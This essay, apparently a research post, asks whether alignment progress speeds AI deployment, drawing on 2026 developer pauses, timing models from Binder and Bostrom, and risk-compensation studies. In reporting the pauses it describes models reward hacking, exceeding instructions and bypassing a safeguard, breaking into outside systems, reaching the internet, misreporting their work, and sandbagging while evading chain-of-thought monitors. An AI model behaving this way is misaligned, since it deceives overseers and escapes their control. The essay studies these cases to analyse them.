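Fixing alignment faults brings deployment forward mainly if developers hold back faulty systems. Several of Wei Dai's readers doubted that they do.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work about ten times, in most cases at least partly because of how a model behaved. The delays usually lasted days or weeks. The companies resumed work once they had repaired or contained the particular fault, without waiting for a general solution to alignment.

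Alignment is only one of the problems that can delay a system's deployment. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. If it did so to finish a task faster, that is an alignment problem. If it should not have had access to the files, there is also a security problem. If a criminal told it to delete them, the problem is misuse. Better alignment doesn't fix a badly configured network, and it may not prevent misuse.

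### What the companies stopped

OpenAI described most of its cases in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The later cases appear in press reports, including ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

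Some of the summer pauses followed incidents during tests of hacking skill. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its records and found that its models had entered real computer systems during similar tests. Much of the work the companies paused was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results.

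| Case in 2026 | Fault or concern | What stopped | For how long | What allowed work to resume | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Model earned rewards by cheating | Part of a training run | Three days of training discarded | Corrected training tasks | Alignment |
| Anthropic, April | Training tasks that were broken or rewarded cheating | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Repaired tasks and a new review process | Alignment |
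| OpenAI, by July | Long-running model exceeded its limits | Internal use | Not published | More training, new tests, monitoring | Alignment and security |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face incident | RL training of models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Isolation, monitoring, stricter alignment standards | Mostly security |
| OpenAI, August | The same incident, and stronger models | Largest RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements | Alignment and security |
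| OpenAI, August | GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Parts of its development and release | Several weeks | Safeguards against criminals and unauthorised actions | Misuse and alignment |
| Anthropic, August | Models entered real systems | Some hacking tests and higher-risk RL training | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Isolation and monitoring | Security and alignment |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models | 11 days | Security repairs and no internet access | Mostly security |
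| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users and exceeded its instructions | Public release | Never released | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November | Alignment |
| Anthropic, November | No particular fault | Pretraining of new models | Six weeks planned | Depends on progress by January | Alignment and security |

In the last case, the delay was a precaution. Anthropic said no safety incident had prompted it, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

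### Faults that better training fixed

OpenAI's long-running model is the clearest example of alignment work ending a pause. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it. It once published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only inside the company. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, worked around a safeguard that blocked it, and said openly that it was doing so. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a barrier. OpenAI's tests had not revealed the new model's behaviour, and the company paused access.

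OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that examines a whole task, since a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something nobody would approve. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and several weeks later had seen no serious evasion.

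This is close to what Critch described, because alignment work gave staff a reason to use a powerful system again. But OpenAI published no dates for the pause, so the time saved is unknown. The case also supports the view that alignment work causes delays, because staff would probably have gone on using the model if nobody had noticed the faults.

Alignment problems held up the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rai reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and that it went beyond its authorised task without checking back. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was also less likely to give up on hard tasks, and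 Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making it more persistent and keeping it within its limits. The persistence that made the model more useful may have caused part of the alignment problem.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in October, customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for an update. A good fix in September could have prevented that delay.

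Further training probably helped to end the delay. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model again. But OpenAI may also have accepted some of the same faults. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so it doesn't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on GPT-6.1.

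OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said cancelling the model was a normal business decision because it wouldn't have been good for users. If he is right, OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait as well as a safety reason. The cancellation fits Wei Dai's view that visible problems hold up releases, but it is weak evidence about whether faults that users would never notice also do.

Anthropic's two spring cases involved faults in training. In February its Mythos Preview model began "reward hacking", or earning rewards without doing the task properly. For example, it added many caveats to score well for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and continued training. By April, staff were producing new training tasks faster than they could check them, so Anthropic froze all changes for about a month. It found problems in more than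 10% of the tasks. Anthropic doesn't say that training itself stopped during the freeze, so the effect on release dates may have been small.

To find out how much damage such tasks can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other computers. Neither the original model nor several released ones misbehaved to the same degree. This suggests that repairing the tasks can prevent worse behaviour, and perhaps a much longer delay after training. But some faulty tasks stayed in use even after they were detected, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

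### Faults that companies contained

A developer can also resume work without making the model much better aligned. A rough formula shows how:

rate of harmful acts = rate of attempts × share of attempts that safeguards miss

Suppose a model tries to leave its restricted environment in one run out of 1,000, and the developer will accept one escape in 10,000 runs. Researchers could make the model ten times less likely to try, or engineers could build a monitor that stops 90% of attempts. If the researchers need 13 weeks and the engineers need three, the developer resumes deployment after three weeks. Alignment research would have to go more than four times as fast to bring that date forward.

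Anthropic seems to have been in this position in August. It blamed its incidents partly on poor security and partly on two alignment faults. The models had been told that their surroundings were simulated, and may have explained away signs that the surroundings were real. They were also willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. By the end of August Anthropic was still investigating these faults and had not fixed them, but it had shortened the delay by building a monitor to improve containment, and had resumed most RL training.

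In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The model's behaviour prompted the pause, but the repairs ANI describes were to security and monitoring. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. By late October they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

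OpenAI's August pauses are harder to classify. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned RL run was on hold while it gathered, among other things, "more evidence of alignment". Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it said it had restarted the run once new safety and security requirements were in place. The run probably had to wait for both. If so, a faster alignment result would have shortened the pause only if the security work had been ready too. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack never reached that stage, because OpenAI deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026).

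Misuse was a larger part of the problem with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI slowed the model's release because of its hacking ability, which Axios reported might be a first for a leading developer (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI feared that criminals would use the model and that it might attack systems by itself. Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for forbidden help. On tests designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. These measures let it release the rest of the model sooner than if it had waited until every function was safe for everyone to use.

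Containment requires extra computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitors used about 20% as much as the model activity they checked. Monitors may also become less effective as models improve, in which case developers would have to rely more on alignment itself.

### Deployments that went ahead

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra had more control over this reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and the monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

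OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. The worrying results came mostly from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring. Without such instructions, Astra behaved better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour. In 56% of runs of another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring whenever outside customers let Astra use tools.

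Other evidence made these results less reassuring. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that Astra was very good at recognising tests and might behave well only to pass them. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable everywhere.

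OpenAI therefore released Astra with a known problem that could hide other problems. It didn't hold the release for a technical fix, so there was no delay for a fix to shorten. OpenAI did the same in November with GPT-6.2, which was better than Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to its system card.

Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems doesn't fully explain these releases, because OpenAI's leaders understood the monitoring problem well enough to describe it publicly. GPT-6.1 seems to differ because it misbehaved in ordinary use, whereas the monitoring problem would matter mainly if a model also tried to deceive people. Leaders who understand a problem will still deploy a model if they think the rest of the evidence is good enough.

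In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It did so when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. Its reasoning was about competition, specifically what would happen if one developer paused alone. The old promise could have applied to problems with alignment, security or misuse, and the revision didn't depend on a technical fix for any of them.

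Anthropic still paused some of its work that year. In mid-August it said that even its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of the month it had disclosed stopping its higher-risk training for several weeks. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, but outsiders then have less reason to expect a long, expensive pause.

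Most of this evidence comes from companies that want to look careful. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI puts growth before safety and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Other developers may have found faults and, without telling anyone, deployed anyway or delayed a model. The ten cases are therefore good evidence that alignment faults can cause delays, but not of how often they do.

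### How long a developer will wait

In the first section's example, slow alignment research left a useful system idle for two years. No delay in 2026 came close to that. If a developer will wait only a limited time, alignment research can bring deployment forward by no more than that time. Let *C* be the capability date, *A* the acceptance date and *W* the longest wait that the developer will tolerate. Then

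deployment date = min(max(*C*, *A*), *C* + *W*)

In the example, the system is useful from month 12. Its estimated risk falls from 8% to the acceptable 1% by month 36 if research is slow, or by month 18 if it is fast.

| Longest wait | Deployment with slow research | Deployment with fast research | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 15, at 3.4% risk | month 15, at 1.4% risk | none |
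| 12 months | month 24, at 2% risk | month 18, at 1% risk | 6 months |
| 24 months or more | month 36, at 1% risk | month 18, at 1% risk | 18 months |

An impatient developer deploys on the same date whether or not alignment research speeds up, but faster research cuts the risk by more than half. The worry that alignment research brings dangerous AI sooner therefore applies most to developers that would otherwise have waited a long time.

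Most of the 2026 delays at OpenAI and Anthropic ended when the company had a fix it considered good enough, so they show that leaders will wait several weeks but not how much longer they would wait. Astra's monitoring problem, which had no quick fix, suggests they might not wait much longer than that. But staff at both companies told Axios in November that some unreleased models might never reach the public because they were harder to control (Exame, *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

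An alignment problem can hold up external deployment for a long time without delaying internal deployment, which may matter more for takeoff. According to Exame, one option under discussion was to keep future models inside the laboratories, where they could still do AI research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks.

### Making alignment evidence a condition

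On 28 September, the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, it also proposed stricter conditions for continuing training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on the most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence about a system's risks, as already used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

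The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that try to exploit their tests. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block further work if this rate passes a set threshold.

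This could stop developers from using good containment as a substitute for alignment. If a run has to meet a separate standard for each, then

restart date = max(alignment date, containment date, monitoring date)

Suppose that after an incident a developer needs six weeks to show that its model is aligned, three to improve containment and four to improve monitoring. If it works on all three at once, it can restart deployment in week six. If alignment research were twice as fast, the alignment evidence would be ready in week three, but the developer would still have to wait until week four for the monitoring, so it would save two weeks. If the alignment evidence had needed only two weeks to begin with, faster research would save no time.

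OpenAI quickly put part of the idea into practice. By November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). A central system checks whether each job may continue and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds. The September guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment, but OpenAI had already introduced an alignment test that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them.

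How much these rules delay deployment depends on who sets the standard. A company that writes and judges its own safety cases can lower the standard when a release is late. Outside assessors could make it harder to do so. OpenAI has agreed to let METR examine alignment and monitoring in its largest RL run, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

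OpenAI went further on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a rule could have blocked GPT-6 Astra, depending on how strict the standard was.

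Under this proposal, the limits could rise as safeguards improved and people gained confidence in alignment methods, so alignment progress would, by design, bring more powerful AI sooner. If governments or companies enforced the limits, that AI would still arrive later than it would without them. InfoCom notes that OpenAI left enforcement open. Altman and Brockman warned that people might lose control even of a fully aligned system if it far exceeded their understanding, so evidence of alignment alone might not justify raising the limits.

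### Customers who wait

Unreliability can stop customers from letting an AI system work alone, even after its developer has released it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because tests don't reveal everything that can go wrong in real use. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but did much worse in hospitals.

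An AI system can be unreliable because it lacks skill or because it is misaligned. A hospital tool that misses sepsis lacks skill, and alignment research wouldn't necessarily improve it. An agent that claims to have finished a job it has abandoned is closer to an alignment problem. In April 2026, Greenblatt forecast that such faults might soon stop being among the main obstacles to using AI, which implies that he thought they still were. His evidence doesn't show how many businesses had the same trouble.

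Safeguards can also make an agent less dependable. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review it. For customers who build Astra into their own software, the task stops. In either case, an agent that a business leaves running overnight may stop partway through. The monitor would interrupt a better-aligned model less often, so the model would be easier to leave unattended.

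A simple calculation shows how alignment could change what customers permit. Suppose a person can check each of an agent's tasks for $30 and always catches a harmful action, which would cost the business $2,000. Checking is worthwhile if

probability of a harmful action × $2,000 > $30

The business should therefore check every task if the agent does something harmful in more than 1.5% of tasks. If alignment research reduces the rate from 3% to 1%, the expected damage falls from $60 to $20 a task, and the business saves money by dropping the checks. The agent then does harmful things a third as often, but those that a person used to catch now get through in one task out of 100.

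The business's decision is sensible if $2,000 covers all the damage. If some of the harm falls on other people, it will stop checking too soon, for the same reason that Krueger's developer deploys too soon. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 as a model for complex professional projects and said its documents follow users' directions more closely, according to Bloomberg. Companies expect customers to pay for that kind of alignment. But customers can judge whether a spreadsheet follows instructions much more easily than whether an agent would evade its monitors, so their caution will mostly delay systems that follow instructions poorly.

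## How much risk a single developer accepts before deploying

The pauses of 2026 show that developers will wait for a fix, but not how low the risk had to fall before they resumed. Even a developer with no rivals has to weigh two dangers. A very powerful system may be misaligned if it is deployed early, but waiting leaves time for a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that an aligned system could have helped to prevent. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits a very simple model of this choice to Binder (2021).

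### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Binder's model assumes that the developer can build superintelligence at any time and has to choose when. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good. If it is misaligned, humanity dies out. The developer wants to make the good outcome as likely as possible, and the best date follows in four steps:

1. Each year of waiting carries a background risk *r* that some other catastrophe destroys humanity. The chance of surviving until year *t* is exp(−*rt*), where exp is the exponential function.
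2. The risk that the system is misaligned starts at *e*₀ and falls at a rate *d*, so in year *t* it is *e* = *e*₀ × exp(−*dt*). The chance of a good outcome from deploying in year *t* is therefore exp(−*rt*) × (1 − *e*).
3. Waiting reduces this chance at a rate *r*, because of the background risk. It also increases it at a rate *d* × *e* / (1 − *e*), because the system becomes more likely to be aligned.
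4. The developer should deploy when the two rates are equal, which happens when

*e* = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

A developer's acceptance threshold is the highest risk at which it would deploy a system rather than wait. If alignment research cuts the system's risk by a tenth each year, the threshold is about 1% when the background risk is 0.1% a year, and about 9% when the background risk is 1% a year. In the second case, another year of research would lower the system's risk by about 0.9 percentage points, but waiting that year would add about as much background risk.

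Short pauses are easy to justify because they add little risk. At a background risk of 1% a year, a six-week pause adds about 0.1 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if it fixes a fault that would add more than that.

If alignment research stopped, *d* would be zero and the threshold would be 100%. The developer should then deploy a system that is almost certainly misaligned, since some other catastrophe would eventually destroy humanity. This strange result depends on the assumptions that the background risk never falls and that the years before deployment have no value of their own.

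### Past and future advances

Suppose a developer deploys once the risk of misalignment falls to a fixed threshold, and research lowers that risk at a continuous rate of *d* per year. A single advance that divides the risk by *k*, without changing the pace of later research, brings deployment forward by ln(*k*)/*d* years. If *d* is 10%, halving the risk brings deployment forward by 6.9 years, but the system is no safer when the developer deploys it because the threshold is the same.

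An advance makes deployment safer only if it immediately brings the risk below the developer's threshold. A developer with a 9% threshold that faces a 12% risk would wait 2.8 years for the risk to fall to 9%. If an advance halves the risk to 6%, the developer deploys immediately at that lower risk.

A lasting increase in the speed of research can make deployment earlier or later. The developer can reduce risk to any given level sooner, but it also has more to gain from waiting, so the level of risk it accepts falls. The figures below come from applying the formula to a system with a 50% initial risk and a background risk of 1% a year.

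| Speed of alignment progress (*d*) | Best time to deploy | Risk of misalignment then | Overall chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | at once | 50% | 50% |
| 2% a year | year 20 | 33% | 54% |
| 3% a year | year 23 | 25% | 60% |
| 10% a year | year 17 | 9% | 77% |
| 50% a year | year 6.5 | 2% | 92% |

Faster progress delays deployment when *d* is below a turning point slightly above 3%, and brings it forward when *d* is higher. The turning point depends on the other numbers. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the turning point is only about 0.3%, so a developer that starts with a very dangerous system and worries only about human extinction will probably deploy sooner if research speeds up.

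A developer with a fairly safe system may do the opposite. If the initial risk is 5%, the background risk is 1% a year and *d* is 10%, the developer should deploy at once. If *d* rises to 30%, the developer should wait about a year and a half, because the system will soon be much safer. A developer has reason to deploy once researchers have made an advance, but reason to wait if they expect one soon.

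In the first section's example, the developer's threshold was fixed at 1%. That is the best threshold when research halves the risk every 12 months and the developer faces a background risk of about 0.7% a year. If research becomes twice as fast, the best threshold falls to 0.5%, and the developer deploys in month 24 instead of month 36, at half the risk. If the threshold had stayed at 1%, it would have deployed in month 18.

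### Developers that fear for their own survival

A government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, even if the chance of human extinction is only 0.1%. If it uses the 1% figure in the formula, it accepts a 9% risk of misalignment, when accepting a 1% risk would be best for humanity.

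If the initial risk is 50% and *d* is 10%, the government deploys in year 17, although humanity would do best to wait until year 39. Humanity's chance of a good outcome is 89% if the government deploys in year 17 and 95% if it waits until year 39.

A company might fear going bankrupt or being overtaken by a rival. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of collapsing each year and considers its collapse as bad as everyone dying, its threshold is 50%. Few company leaders would admit to this view. If they consider a collapse only a hundredth as bad as everyone dying, the chance of collapse adds about 0.1 percentage points to *r*, and the threshold stays low.

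If a single developer decides when to deploy and estimates the risk correctly, an alignment advance never makes the outcome worse in this model, because the developer deploys no later and at no higher a risk. This holds even if the advance leads the developer to deploy at a risk far above humanity's threshold. In the earlier example, the government's threshold is 9% and humanity's is 1%. An advance that halves the risk from 12% to 6% leads the government to deploy at once, and humanity has a 94% chance of a good outcome. Without the advance, the government deploys 2.8 years later at a 9% risk, and humanity's chance is about 91%.

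The advance can do harm if somebody would have used the delay. Suppose a new law might, within those 2.8 years, force the government to wait until the risk was 1%. If it did, humanity's chance of a good outcome would be almost 97%. The advance does more harm than good if the chance of such a law is above about 56%.

It can also do harm if the developer's estimate leaves out Wei Dai's illegible problems, because the formula gives the best date only if *e* includes every way the system could be misaligned.

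### Counting only people alive today

Binder's model treats a catastrophe as a loss for humanity as a whole. Bostrom instead asks which arrival date for superintelligence would give people alive today the most remaining years of life. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive today will eventually die if nobody builds it.

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch increases life expectancy as long as

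(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

The risk of failure therefore has to be below about 97%. The calculation leaves out a lot, including the option of waiting for a safer system, so Bostrom doesn't call such a risk acceptable.

To add that option, he assumes that alignment research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. His assumptions lead to almost the same formula as Binder's:

threshold = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *d*)

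Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400, or 0.07%). Since *m*₁ is tiny, this is Binder's formula with ordinary mortality as the background risk. If research reduces the risk of failure by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%. This is higher than Binder's 1% mostly because the developer here is trying to prevent ordinary deaths rather than extinction.

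A leader who expected to live only another 20 years and considered nothing else would accept a risk of about 32%. Bostrom notes that old, ill and very poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch.

The delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends on these assumptions are as follows.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
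| None | none | none | none | none | none |
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

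Bostrom printed 14.3 years where the table has 31.4. A reader who recalculated the results found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

Every column shows the same rise and fall as Binder's model, with the longest delays at intermediate rates of progress. Bostrom explains that people gain little by waiting when progress is very slow, and have little need to wait long when it is very fast.

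A more elaborate version discounts future years by 3%, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and gives each additional year of life less value than the one before. It also supports the point about single advances. If the risk falls by 50% a year, it is best to launch after 4.2 years when the initial risk is 80% and after 2.3 years when it is 20%, but the risk at launch is about 4% in both cases.

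Bostrom also considers safety progress that changes speed. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for the next year, and at 5% a year after that. With an initial risk of 20% or 50%, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years, when progress slows to 5%. A developer following this reasoning waits to deploy until safety research slows down. Bostrom therefore favours moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

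He finds that safety tests can also make the launch earlier or later. In one scenario, adding tests brings the average launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. In another, it delays the launch by almost two years and reduces the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. The tests benefit existing people on balance in both scenarios, because the developer learns from them which systems to launch early and which to hold back.

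### The objection about future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today. Bostrom's calculation gives no weight to the later generations who would never exist if everyone died. His own footnote illustrates the problem by letting the risk of failure stand for the share of people who die. A 20% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 20% of people, although humanity could recover only from the second.

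Haggstrom adds that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and says Bostrom never mentions consent.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Habryka similarly objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. Haggstrom had anticipated such an answer and thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

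The reader who found the mistake in the table also tested how much the objection matters, by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Bostrom's case for an early launch therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight. His argument may still describe how some developers will behave, since leaders who want to live to see the benefits have a reason to accept far more risk than humanity should.

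### Whether people offset safety improvements

In Binder's model, the developer responds to a single alignment advance by deploying earlier, which usually cancels the whole reduction in risk at deployment. Taking more risk in response to a safety improvement is called risk compensation, and researchers have studied it most thoroughly in drivers.

In the 1960s, the United States began to require safety features in new cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers responded by taking more risks. In a related article the same year, he concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman thought that the rules saved people inside cars but that more people outside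 them died. If so, drivers used the added safety to travel faster, and some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians and cyclists. This resembles Krueger's ditch of danger, where outsiders bear most of the risk.

Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations for changes over time and found them too unstable for prediction. *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (Robertson, 1981) examined 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that the rules had prevented about 37,000 deaths in four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

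Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the safety features saved far more lives than were lost to those risks. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's model to better data and found little or no offsetting.

Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, studied airbags and antilock brakes by following 1,307 drivers in Washington State for up to five years. Earlier studies had compared whole states or countries, so they could not show whether new safety features prevented accidents or simply attracted careful drivers. Winston and colleagues found that careful drivers were more likely to have these features, but that neither feature significantly reduced collisions or injuries.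 They suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

However, the study didn't measure speed, and only 32 of the 646 accidents in the original sample involved even a possible injury. Engineers had expected early airbags to reduce the chance of injury by about 20%, a change that would be hard to detect with so few cases. The study is better evidence that some offsetting occurs than that it cancels the whole benefit.

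Racing drivers may offset more of the benefit of safety measures. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. But a 2010 study described in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* found that a compulsory head and neck restraint in NASCAR, an American racing series, almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, while accidents per race rose. The NASCAR drivers seem to have taken more risks and still been much safer.

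Science Serving Society, a website on traffic safety, uses a number *f* to compare such results:

actual safety gain = expected safety gain × (1 + *f*)

*f* is 0 if people don't change their behaviour and −1 if their changes cancel the whole safety gain. Studies have found values above 0, where a safety measure works better than engineers expected, and below −1, where it makes people less safe.

The same scale can describe a developer. Suppose the developer would have deployed a system at an 8% risk, research reduces the risk by 10% a year, and a single advance then halves the remaining risk.

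| Developer's response | *f* | Risk at deployment | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same date | 0 | 4% | none |
| Offsets a quarter of the gain | −0.25 | 5% | 2.2 years earlier |
| Offsets the whole gain | −1 | 8% | 6.9 years earlier |

If developers behave like the drivers that Crandall and Graham studied, alignment advances will bring deployment forward somewhat but still make it safer. The comparison is uncertain, though, because drivers risk their own lives every time they speed and learn from near misses, whereas the developer of a superintelligent system may have only one chance and must rely on its own estimate of the risk.

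That estimate could lead the developer to deploy so early that the risk is higher than it would have been without the advance. Suppose the advance halves the developer's estimate of the risk but reduces the true risk by only a quarter. The developer still deploys 6.9 years earlier, when its estimate is 8%, but the true risk is then 12%.

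## How competition between developers changes the answer

The developer in Binder's model can wait for the best date because nobody else can finish first. A developer with rivals risks letting one of them finish first if it waits, even though its system becomes safer in the meantime. If one of three competing companies skips a month of safety work and finishes early, it gets all the benefit of its lead, while most of the added risk falls on others, as in Krueger's ditch of danger.

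A safety advance can therefore speed up AI development. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align most AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. The post explains this with a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues, in which companies can get more performance by accepting more risk. The breakthrough lowers the risk at any given level of performance, so companies pursue higher performance to beat their rivals, and the added risk can cancel out the entire safety gain.

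For example, a company might accept an 8% risk of disaster to build a system that scores 100 on some measure of performance. An alignment breakthrough then cuts the risk at that score to 4%. If the company raises the score until the risk is back at 8%, its customers get a better system, but the risk is the same as before the breakthrough. If its technology can't take the score past 110, where the risk is 5%, the risk still falls by three percentage points instead of four.

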